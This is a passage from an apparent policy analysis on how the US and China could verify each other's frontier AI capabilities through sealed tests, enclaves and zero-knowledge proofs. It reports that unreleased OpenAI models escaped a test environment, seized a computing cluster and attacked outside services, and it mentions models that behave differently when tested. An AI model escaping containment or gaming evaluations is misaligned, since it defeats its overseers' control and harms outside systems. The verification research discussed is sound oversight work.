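The numbers are also hard to compare. Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured its loss on text from its own codebase, where it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Outsiders do not have that text. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,300, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.81. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters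 instead would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts.

Even a perfectly comparable loss would not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as 机器之心 reports them, show how much this matters.

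| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit on loss set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

A developer can also easily make a model's loss worse on purpose. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its loss is infinite. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but might miss subtler ones without reading the training program and data. Kaplan argues that a low score on a capability index is harder to fake, because a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie. This is a good argument about companies, but a government laboratory with a secret model has no customers.

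### Published weights and closed models

Anyone can test a model whose weights are public. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. China had reason to suspect bias, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which restricts chip exports to China, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance. But anyone who doubted the DeepSeek scores could download the same weights and repeat the tests.

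Outsiders can test a closed model only as far as its owner allows. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, because the companies gave them access. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model tested. That November the two institutes and Singapore's also ran a joint exercise on Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published, and found that small differences in method could change the results. A and B would have to agree on the method in much more detail than these three governments, which were friendly and could all inspect the model.

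Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models, while the leading American companies keep theirs closed. The US government can therefore test these Chinese models as extensively as it wants, and can retrain them to bring out hidden abilities. The Chinese government can at most query an American model through a service that the model's owner may change or withdraw. The model will also refuse many dangerous requests, so a test of its hacking skills may measure only its tendency to refuse, and only the owner can supply a version without those refusals.

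Publishing model weights puts China in a weak position to ask for a swap, because it has already given away what it would offer. Its bargaining power comes from models its companies have not published. The published weights show only the minimum of what China can do.

### Hiding the model and the questions

Secrecy also matters to the side that writes the test. If B saw A's questions beforehand, it could train its model to pass or fail them. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, also warn that tests for chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities can expose national security information, because a good question shows what its author knows. They consider verification methods more suitable for rivals to research together.

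Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (*Attestable Audits*, 2025) built a system that tests a model without showing the model to the auditor or the test to the developer. The developer sends an encrypted model to a secure enclave in Amazon's cloud, and the auditor sends an encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result, with a signed statement linking that result to the hashes of the model and the test.

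Researchers tried the method on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. They had to compress the model because the enclave had little memory.

| | Enclave, compressed model | Ordinary AI chip, full model |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

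The enclave cost about 48 times as much. A long test using 10 million tokens would take 63 days in the enclave, compared with 14 hours on the chip. Most of the difference came from running the model on ordinary processors, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that AI chips with built-in enclaves could reduce the extra cost to about five times. When they wrote, such enclaves could not span the several chips that leading models need. The lower score should also worry A, because a state that wants its model to look weak would welcome a test that requires a compressed version.

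Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on enclave hardware from several makers, so that each side can rely on a result from a maker it trusts. But every extra machine would hold the secret model and questions, and one faulty machine could leak them. If A and B used one American and one Chinese enclave, both could believe the result, but they would also have reason to fear for their secrets. The sealed room in Cankaya's design would suit them better, because guards and walls keep the data in even if a computer inside is compromised.

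The zero-knowledge proofs of test scores that Liang and colleagues designed don't require a trusted chip, but they hide less, because the model's owner has to see the questions to compute the proof. Each question can therefore be used in only one test. At the published speed for a 13-billion-parameter model, a proof covering 500 questions of up to 512 tokens each would take one A100 about 18 hours, counting only the main operations. The proof also covers a copy of the model with rounded weights, so A would want evidence that the copy was as capable as the original.

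In this method, the auditor fixes a range of acceptable scores in advance but also learns the actual score. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) shows that a proof can keep a score secret and reveal only whether the score passes a threshold. It uses this to prove whether a text was probably in a model's training data. The same technique could show that B's model scored below an agreed danger level without revealing how far below.

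### When a laboratory has to judge

All these methods work best when a computer can mark the answers. A program can check whether a model has broken into a test network, but not whether a new molecule is as toxic as the model predicts or whether an expert would find a weapons plan convincing. As models pass the simpler tests, more of the useful ones will depend on judgements that a program cannot make.

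Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no general method can check such claims and keep the underlying data secret. Suppose B claims to have a molecule that passes 100 laboratory tests, and only the laboratory can determine whether a given molecule passes. A cheat could pick any molecule, pretend that it had passed all 100 tests, and otherwise behave as an honest prover would. A can catch the cheat only by sending that molecule to the laboratory, which requires learning what the molecule is. A check that reliably catches cheats will therefore also expose an honest prover's secret. More computing time does not help, and neither does having two AI systems argue opposite sides.

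The proof treats test results as random, so nobody can predict them without asking. Real chemistry has patterns, so a private check may be possible for some questions. The result also doesn't apply to any test that a computer can mark by itself, including pretraining loss and multiple choice.

Chiesa and colleagues also propose a solution. If the laboratory signs each result, B can prove in zero knowledge that it holds genuine signatures on 100 passes. A then learns nothing about the molecule, but the laboratory sees everything B submits. In a test of weapons skills, a neutral laboratory would hold designs for possible weapons from both states, so A and B would be wise to limit their exchange to tests that a computer can mark.

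### A sealed exchange between A and B

Suppose A and B want to compare hacking ability. They could proceed as follows.

1. On the same day, each publishes a hash of the weights of the model it declares to be its strongest.
2. Each then writes 250 problems and encrypts them for the test rooms.
3. Each model takes all 500 problems in a sealed room in its own country. The number of attempts, the tools and a short period of extra training are the same for both.
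4. Computers trusted by each side turn the score into one of four bands (below 25%, 25% to 50%, 50% to 75%, and above), encrypt the band, and sign a statement that it is correct.
5. Trustees who share the key open both bands once both signed results have arrived.

The states submit their models before the problems, so neither can train its declared model on those problems. A could still write problems it knows its own model will fail, so the rooms should compare each model's results on the two halves of the problem set and report any large gap.

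The trustees can release results on the condition that both sides deliver one, because they can check that both sides' computers signed the sealed band. If B never delivers a result, A's stays sealed. This condition could not work for descriptions of training runs, because the trustees cannot tell whether a sealed description is true.

Suppose A's model would score 74% on average and B's 52%. Exact scores would show a lead of 22 points, while the bands would usually show only that both models scored between 50% and 75%. On a test of 500 problems, A's model has about a 30% chance of reaching the top band by luck, so neither state should infer much from a single change of band. An exact score on that test can carry almost nine bits of information, and a band at most two. Matching bands might still tell the two states that they are close, and in the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, that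 knowledge leads rivals to cut safety.

The test would also have to happen soon after training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that developers wait some days before using a new internal model for AI research, according to 机器之心. A and B could test their models during such a wait, provided each told the other that it had a new model.

### Proving that there is no stronger model

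The sealed exchange stops B from claiming an ability it lacks, but B may prefer to seem weaker than it is, so that A does not speed up or demand restrictions. B could do this by submitting last year's model. The signed result would be accurate and every proof would pass, because the test and the proofs cover only the weights B chose to commit to and cannot rule out the existence of a stronger model.

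A could make such a substitution harder by tying the tests to the models B actually uses. B would commit to every model running in its declared data centres, and A would check randomly chosen records of their work against those commitments, as in Cankaya's system. Enough checks would probably expose a stronger, undeclared model that did even a small share of the recorded work, but B could still run that model outside those data centres.

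Outside evaluators working inside the laboratories could test unreleased models and might notice if staff were using something better than the declared model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access like that of the company's own risk teams, and 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has made a similar commitment. China and the United States seem much less likely to let each other's evaluators into their military laboratories. The two governments might accept evaluators from neutral countries at commercial companies, but the military laboratories would remain unchecked.

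B would need few chips to run a strong model, and none to store it on a disk. Two ordinary servers, each with eight H100s, could hold a one-terabyte model, but they could run only a few copies. To speed up a whole national research programme, B would need thousands of chips, which it would have to take from monitored sites or keep out of A's count. A thorough chip count could therefore limit how widely B used a secret model, but it would do little to stop B from using a few copies to search for weaknesses in A's computer networks.

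## What American and Chinese experts propose, and what the governments have agreed

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They did not promise to declare training runs, list data centres or exchange test results. Experts in both countries want the governments to go further but disagree about what should come first.

### One agreement in two wordings

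A few days before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system of alerts about AI incidents. The two teams were in the middle of trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls.

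After the visit, each government published its own list of results, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The passages on AI, quoted together in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly.

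| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" a dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of one |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
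| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI". Researchers usually reserve "super intelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to avoid disclosing a failure in an ordinary model could argue that it was not an "SI incident", though the difference in wording may be harmless.

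Neither passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. In mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, had wanted a joint statement from the two presidents.

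Both governments describe their relationship as reciprocal, but neither applies the word to information about AI. The only reciprocal exchange with a figure in the Chinese list is a $30 billion tariff reduction. AI is seventh of the list's eight items.

Both passages leave much to each government's discretion. In July 2026, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, according to an August report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. If this happened again, the passages would not clearly require Washington to tell Beijing. An alert would help China protect its networks, but it would also reveal something about what the models could do, which is the difficulty Ding found with voluntary warnings. If the United States sent ten alerts and China sent none, neither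 passage would entitle the United States to an explanation.

### The November talks and Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said that the talks would cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting to "exchange best practices", which means sharing testing methods rather than results. Shared methods would still be useful, because even when institutes on friendly terms tested Llama 3.1 together, they found that small differences in procedure changed the scores. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to keep competing.

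Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

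The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement is broader than the understanding that Xi reached with President Joe Biden in 2024, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side could easily check the other's conduct, because someone who watches a missile strike cannot tell whether an officer approved the target or merely pressed a button when a computer suggested one.

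American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for an earlier dialogue, which lapsed after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to staffing, because the diplomats and White House officials who ran the talks had neither the technical skill to assess advanced models nor authority over them. That is plausible, but an incoming president who distrusted his predecessor's policies might have dropped a well-staffed dialogue too.

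### Where the experts would start

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, suggested "selective sharing" at a discussion there in October. The two sides would begin by sharing limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and gradually share more. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) also reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted technical exchanges without binding reciprocal restraints. For example, the two sides could compare ways of testing models that behave differently when they detect a test. Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026).

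Each side would give up very little in these exchanges, so the governments could start at once, but for the same reason the exchanges would provide little evidence of whether the governments would ever share anything sensitive. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was more doubtful. When asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage, he answered, "The short answer is no." He said that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need.

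IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a more formal structure, with a coordinating group, civilian and military subgroups, and a joint review after each incident. The review would improve on the September agreement by letting either side question an alert that seemed late or incomplete.

The Asia Society expects progress to depend on institutions, and argues that in both countries the people who know how to test advanced models are separate from the officials who have power over them. The main American testing body, CAISI, cannot block a model's release. The White House pushed out CAISI's new head in April 2026 after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, is a network of institutes that does no testing itself, though several of its members do.

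An American executive order of June 2026 shows how this could obstruct an exchange. It invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to powerful models before release, mainly to test how well the models can hack. The benchmark is classified because the level at which a model counts as dangerous could reveal something about American cyber operations. The United States could hardly exchange scores on a test whose pass mark it keeps secret, so the two countries would need a separate test designed for the exchange.

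The Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years, starting with narrow measures against risks that both governments already recognise, such as misuse in cyberattacks and biology. It thinks chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest to start with, since neither government wants other countries or terrorists to acquire such weapons. But good test questions about those weapons would themselves expose secrets, as Bucknall and colleagues warned. The schedule is also tight, because IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, and a two-year process that began in mid-2026 would not end until the middle of that year.

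IFP would build the verification tools first. It wants CAISI and industry to run a consortium that would set up hardware testbeds and build a fully verifiable data centre, while intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing without the other country's cooperation. The US government would then use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. IFP also wants tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend the American lead and gain time and leverage. This conflicts with the work on verification, because stricter controls would give China another reason to see verification as a means of holding it back, and a longer lead would give the United States less reason to accept disclosure itself.

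Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a trial system that the hardware company is building on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system uses network taps and re-runs some of the chips' work, much as in Cankaya's design. Amodo's partner Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes the results, including failures. The two companies want governments to say which claims matter most, such as that certain chips are doing only inference or that a laboratory is using a model that has passed agreed tests.

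In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that cooperation should come before trust is rebuilt. Dong proposes that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere first agree on which abilities to test and what evidence to require before release. Independent bodies would run tests that others could repeat, and AI systems would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. Dong also complains that American institutions currently set most of the standards for closed American models, then use terms such as "frontier threshold" to shut out competitors.

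The demand for repeatable tests is hard to meet without access to closed models. The Asia Society notes that Chinese researchers consider such access essential to any serious assessment, while officials in Washington may interpret this as a request for American technology. Sealed test rooms would partly address this concern by letting both sides confirm a score without handing over the model.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by American, Chinese and European researchers, was published five days after the Shenzhen meeting. It proposes turning shared goals into concrete claims and checking them with three complementary approaches. As the names suggest, oversight-based verification relies mainly on people such as auditors, proof-based verification on mathematical or cryptographic evidence, and infrastructure-based verification on chips and data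 centres. The paper also calls for research on methods that both countries can trust, and acknowledges that some methods are much less mature than others.

| Proposal | First step | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chan | Share limited information about incidents | Add other information piece by piece |
| Asia Society | Open technical talks on cyber and biological misuse, under political oversight | Take up loss of control and self-improving AI |
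| IFP | Build and test verification tools at home | Prepare verification measures with China |
| Amodo | Test equipment on single racks | Make it sturdier and more precise |
| Dong | Agree on tests and evidence | Monitor continuously through independent bodies |
| Shih and colleagues | Turn shared goals into checkable claims | Develop methods that both sides trust |

No pair of rival states has tried any of these sequences, so the case for each rests on expert judgement. The experts also have their own interests, since Amodo builds the equipment it recommends and IFP wants the United States to stay ahead. People with such different aims still agree on starting work before the governments trust each other, which is mildly encouraging. But Dong and Amodo rely on the same Cold War precedents, so their agreement does not amount to two independent findings. People who write about verification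 are also probably more optimistic about it than most negotiators. The two governments' September announcement is stronger evidence of what they would accept now, and it falls short of nearly everything in the table.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley doubts that better tools will be enough. He argues that the problems of verification feed one another:

1. A state that fears spying restricts what monitors may see.
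2. The restrictions leave the other state unsure whether its rival is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter verification.
4. Stricter verification requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

History strongly supports the claim that fear of spying leads states to restrict inspectors' access. This fear is central to Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare, and Iraq had good reason for it in the 1990s. But states have often limited access without refusing it. Brazil, for example, covered its centrifuges but let inspectors see the pipes.

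The technology helps most by letting inspectors remove most doubt with only restricted access. In the neutron test for warheads, the inspector can catch a fake while learning almost nothing about the design. Similarly, State A could learn a great deal from 3,000 randomly chosen records while State B kept all the others private. But much of the doubt about AI will concern undeclared data centres, and B could not remove that doubt even by opening every declared building.

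How governments respond to doubt depends on politics. Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which shows that monitoring capability does not by itself determine what counts as "adequate" verification. Engineers can measure how often an instrument misses a violation or raises a false alarm, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Suppose one government thinks there is a one in five chance that another will attempt a secret training run, and monitors would catch 95% of attempts. The chance of an undetected run is then 1%. A government that expects such a run to set it back a few months might accept that risk, while one that expects permanent defeat might not.

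Daley warns that opponents can exploit this by presenting every imaginable evasion as proof that nobody could verify the agreement. They did so in the debate over muffled nuclear tests. Doubt can also lead governments to narrow an agreement rather than demand stricter checks. In 1963 the two superpowers dropped underground tests from the treaty instead of settling how many inspections would be enough. A and B could similarly leave out military data centres, but this would weaken their agreement.

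Greater assurance does not always require more access. Better satellites made SALT I possible without inspections. Daley argues that better monitoring can make a state less willing to sign an AI agreement, because software that is better at spotting a forbidden training run in power data and usage logs is also better at extracting secrets from them. This is a serious objection to sharing logs, but a weaker one to using a sealed room that releases only short, agreed answers.

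Daley gives no numbers, but a hypothetical example shows when his loop would end. Suppose A asks for ten extra records a day, B responds by closing off other data, and A then asks for five more. If each later demand is also half the one before, A will ask for 20 records in all, and the two can settle. If each demand is nine-tenths of the one before, the total is 100. The process continues forever only if each demand is at least as large as the last, so an agreement could survive the loop if something kept each round smaller than the one before.

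To address this, Daley wants the inspected state to be able to check what monitors collect and keep, and a technical body to test how much leaks when someone repeats queries or combines the answers with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but this falls far short of protecting a whole agreement against a hostile state. He also wants to test doubts before a treaty debate begins, using agreed assumptions about how a state might cheat, independent replication of results and published margins of error. A panel that both sides trusted would handle the sensitive cases and publish only its conclusions, to avoid showing states how to cheat. Joint tests would run in short cycles and might begin as separate national or unofficial exercises.

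He also proposes that the parties agree on penalties in advance, ranging from closer inspection to suspended market access. The audit dispute between Washington and Beijing suggests that losing market access can lead a government to change its position, at least when the secrets involved are not very sensitive.

More hopeful writers answer parts of this argument. Harack and colleagues think states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and Lucid's testbed already does some of the adversarial testing that Daley asks for. Dong points to cryptographic proofs that keep a model's weights and data secret. Daley accepts that, under stated assumptions, such proofs can limit what their own messages reveal, but replies that Washington and Beijing would still have to decide how much risk to accept and who should judge ambiguous evidence. Dong concedes much of this and expects arguments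 over red lines and the origin of test data to continue. They disagree mainly about how much technical tools can reduce what must be settled politically, and a trial on a few racks of chips is too small to resolve that disagreement.

### Why a leader might refuse

All these proposals assume that both governments want something from the exchange. Daley concedes that a country that expected to keep its lead would have no reason to take part. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

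This objection is stronger the surer the leader is that its lead will last. Suppose A, the leader, values secrecy at 10 if its lead lasts, and values B's disclosures at 5 if it does not. A then gains from an exchange only if it puts the chance of a lasting lead below one in three. Recent evidence gives the United States some reason to doubt that its lead will last. China Daily reports that in October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. But benchmarks can hide a gap when many models score near the maximum, and American laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell.

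A leader may also have less to lose from disclosure than it fears. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which reprints IFP's list, argues that most leading companies in both countries probably already know the industry's general technical measurements, so publishing them is unlikely to change the balance. That is a good reason to consider such disclosures safe, but they would also do little to reassure a rival, because they would tell it almost nothing new.

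A country that leads in AI can still be harmed by the mistakes of one that is behind. If a Chinese model escaped, as OpenAI's models did in July, and attacked American networks, Washington would benefit from an early alert however far ahead American laboratories were. The country that is behind could also accept limits on its own research in exchange for what it learns from the leader, as in Stafford and Trager's model. These arguments support exchanging alerts, and perhaps sharing older knowledge in return for such limits, but they give a confident leader little reason to reveal the size of its next training run.

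### Demonstrating compliance without a treaty

A government that will not sign an agreement to exchange information can still choose a claim about itself and offer evidence for it without waiting for a treaty. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has explored this approach, which it calls demonstrative verification. Patton and Podvig's plan for showing that missile silos are empty is one example.

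State A might claim that 20 named halls of chips run only inference. Each month, it would commit to their records, then open three halls, chosen using a public source of random numbers, to checks. If four halls were training models, the chance of selecting at least one of them would be about 51% in one month and 88% over three months.

This would suit a cautious leader. A would choose the subject, could stop at any time and would reveal only what it chose to. It would also test its equipment in public, and B's experts could look for flaws before their government had agreed to anything. IFP's verifiable data centre could serve as the first site. If B answered with its own demonstration, the two would have begun the kind of exchange Osgood recommended, in which neither side's first step depends on a promise.

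Because A chooses which halls to demonstrate, it would naturally pick ones with nothing to hide, and showing that 20 halls comply would not prove that a twenty-first does. The missile version also has the advantage that anyone can buy a satellite photograph of an open silo, whereas the evidence about A's chips would come from taps and computers inside A's own buildings. A could let B's engineers take apart identical copies of the equipment, chosen at random, but then A could no longer carry out the demonstration without B's cooperation.
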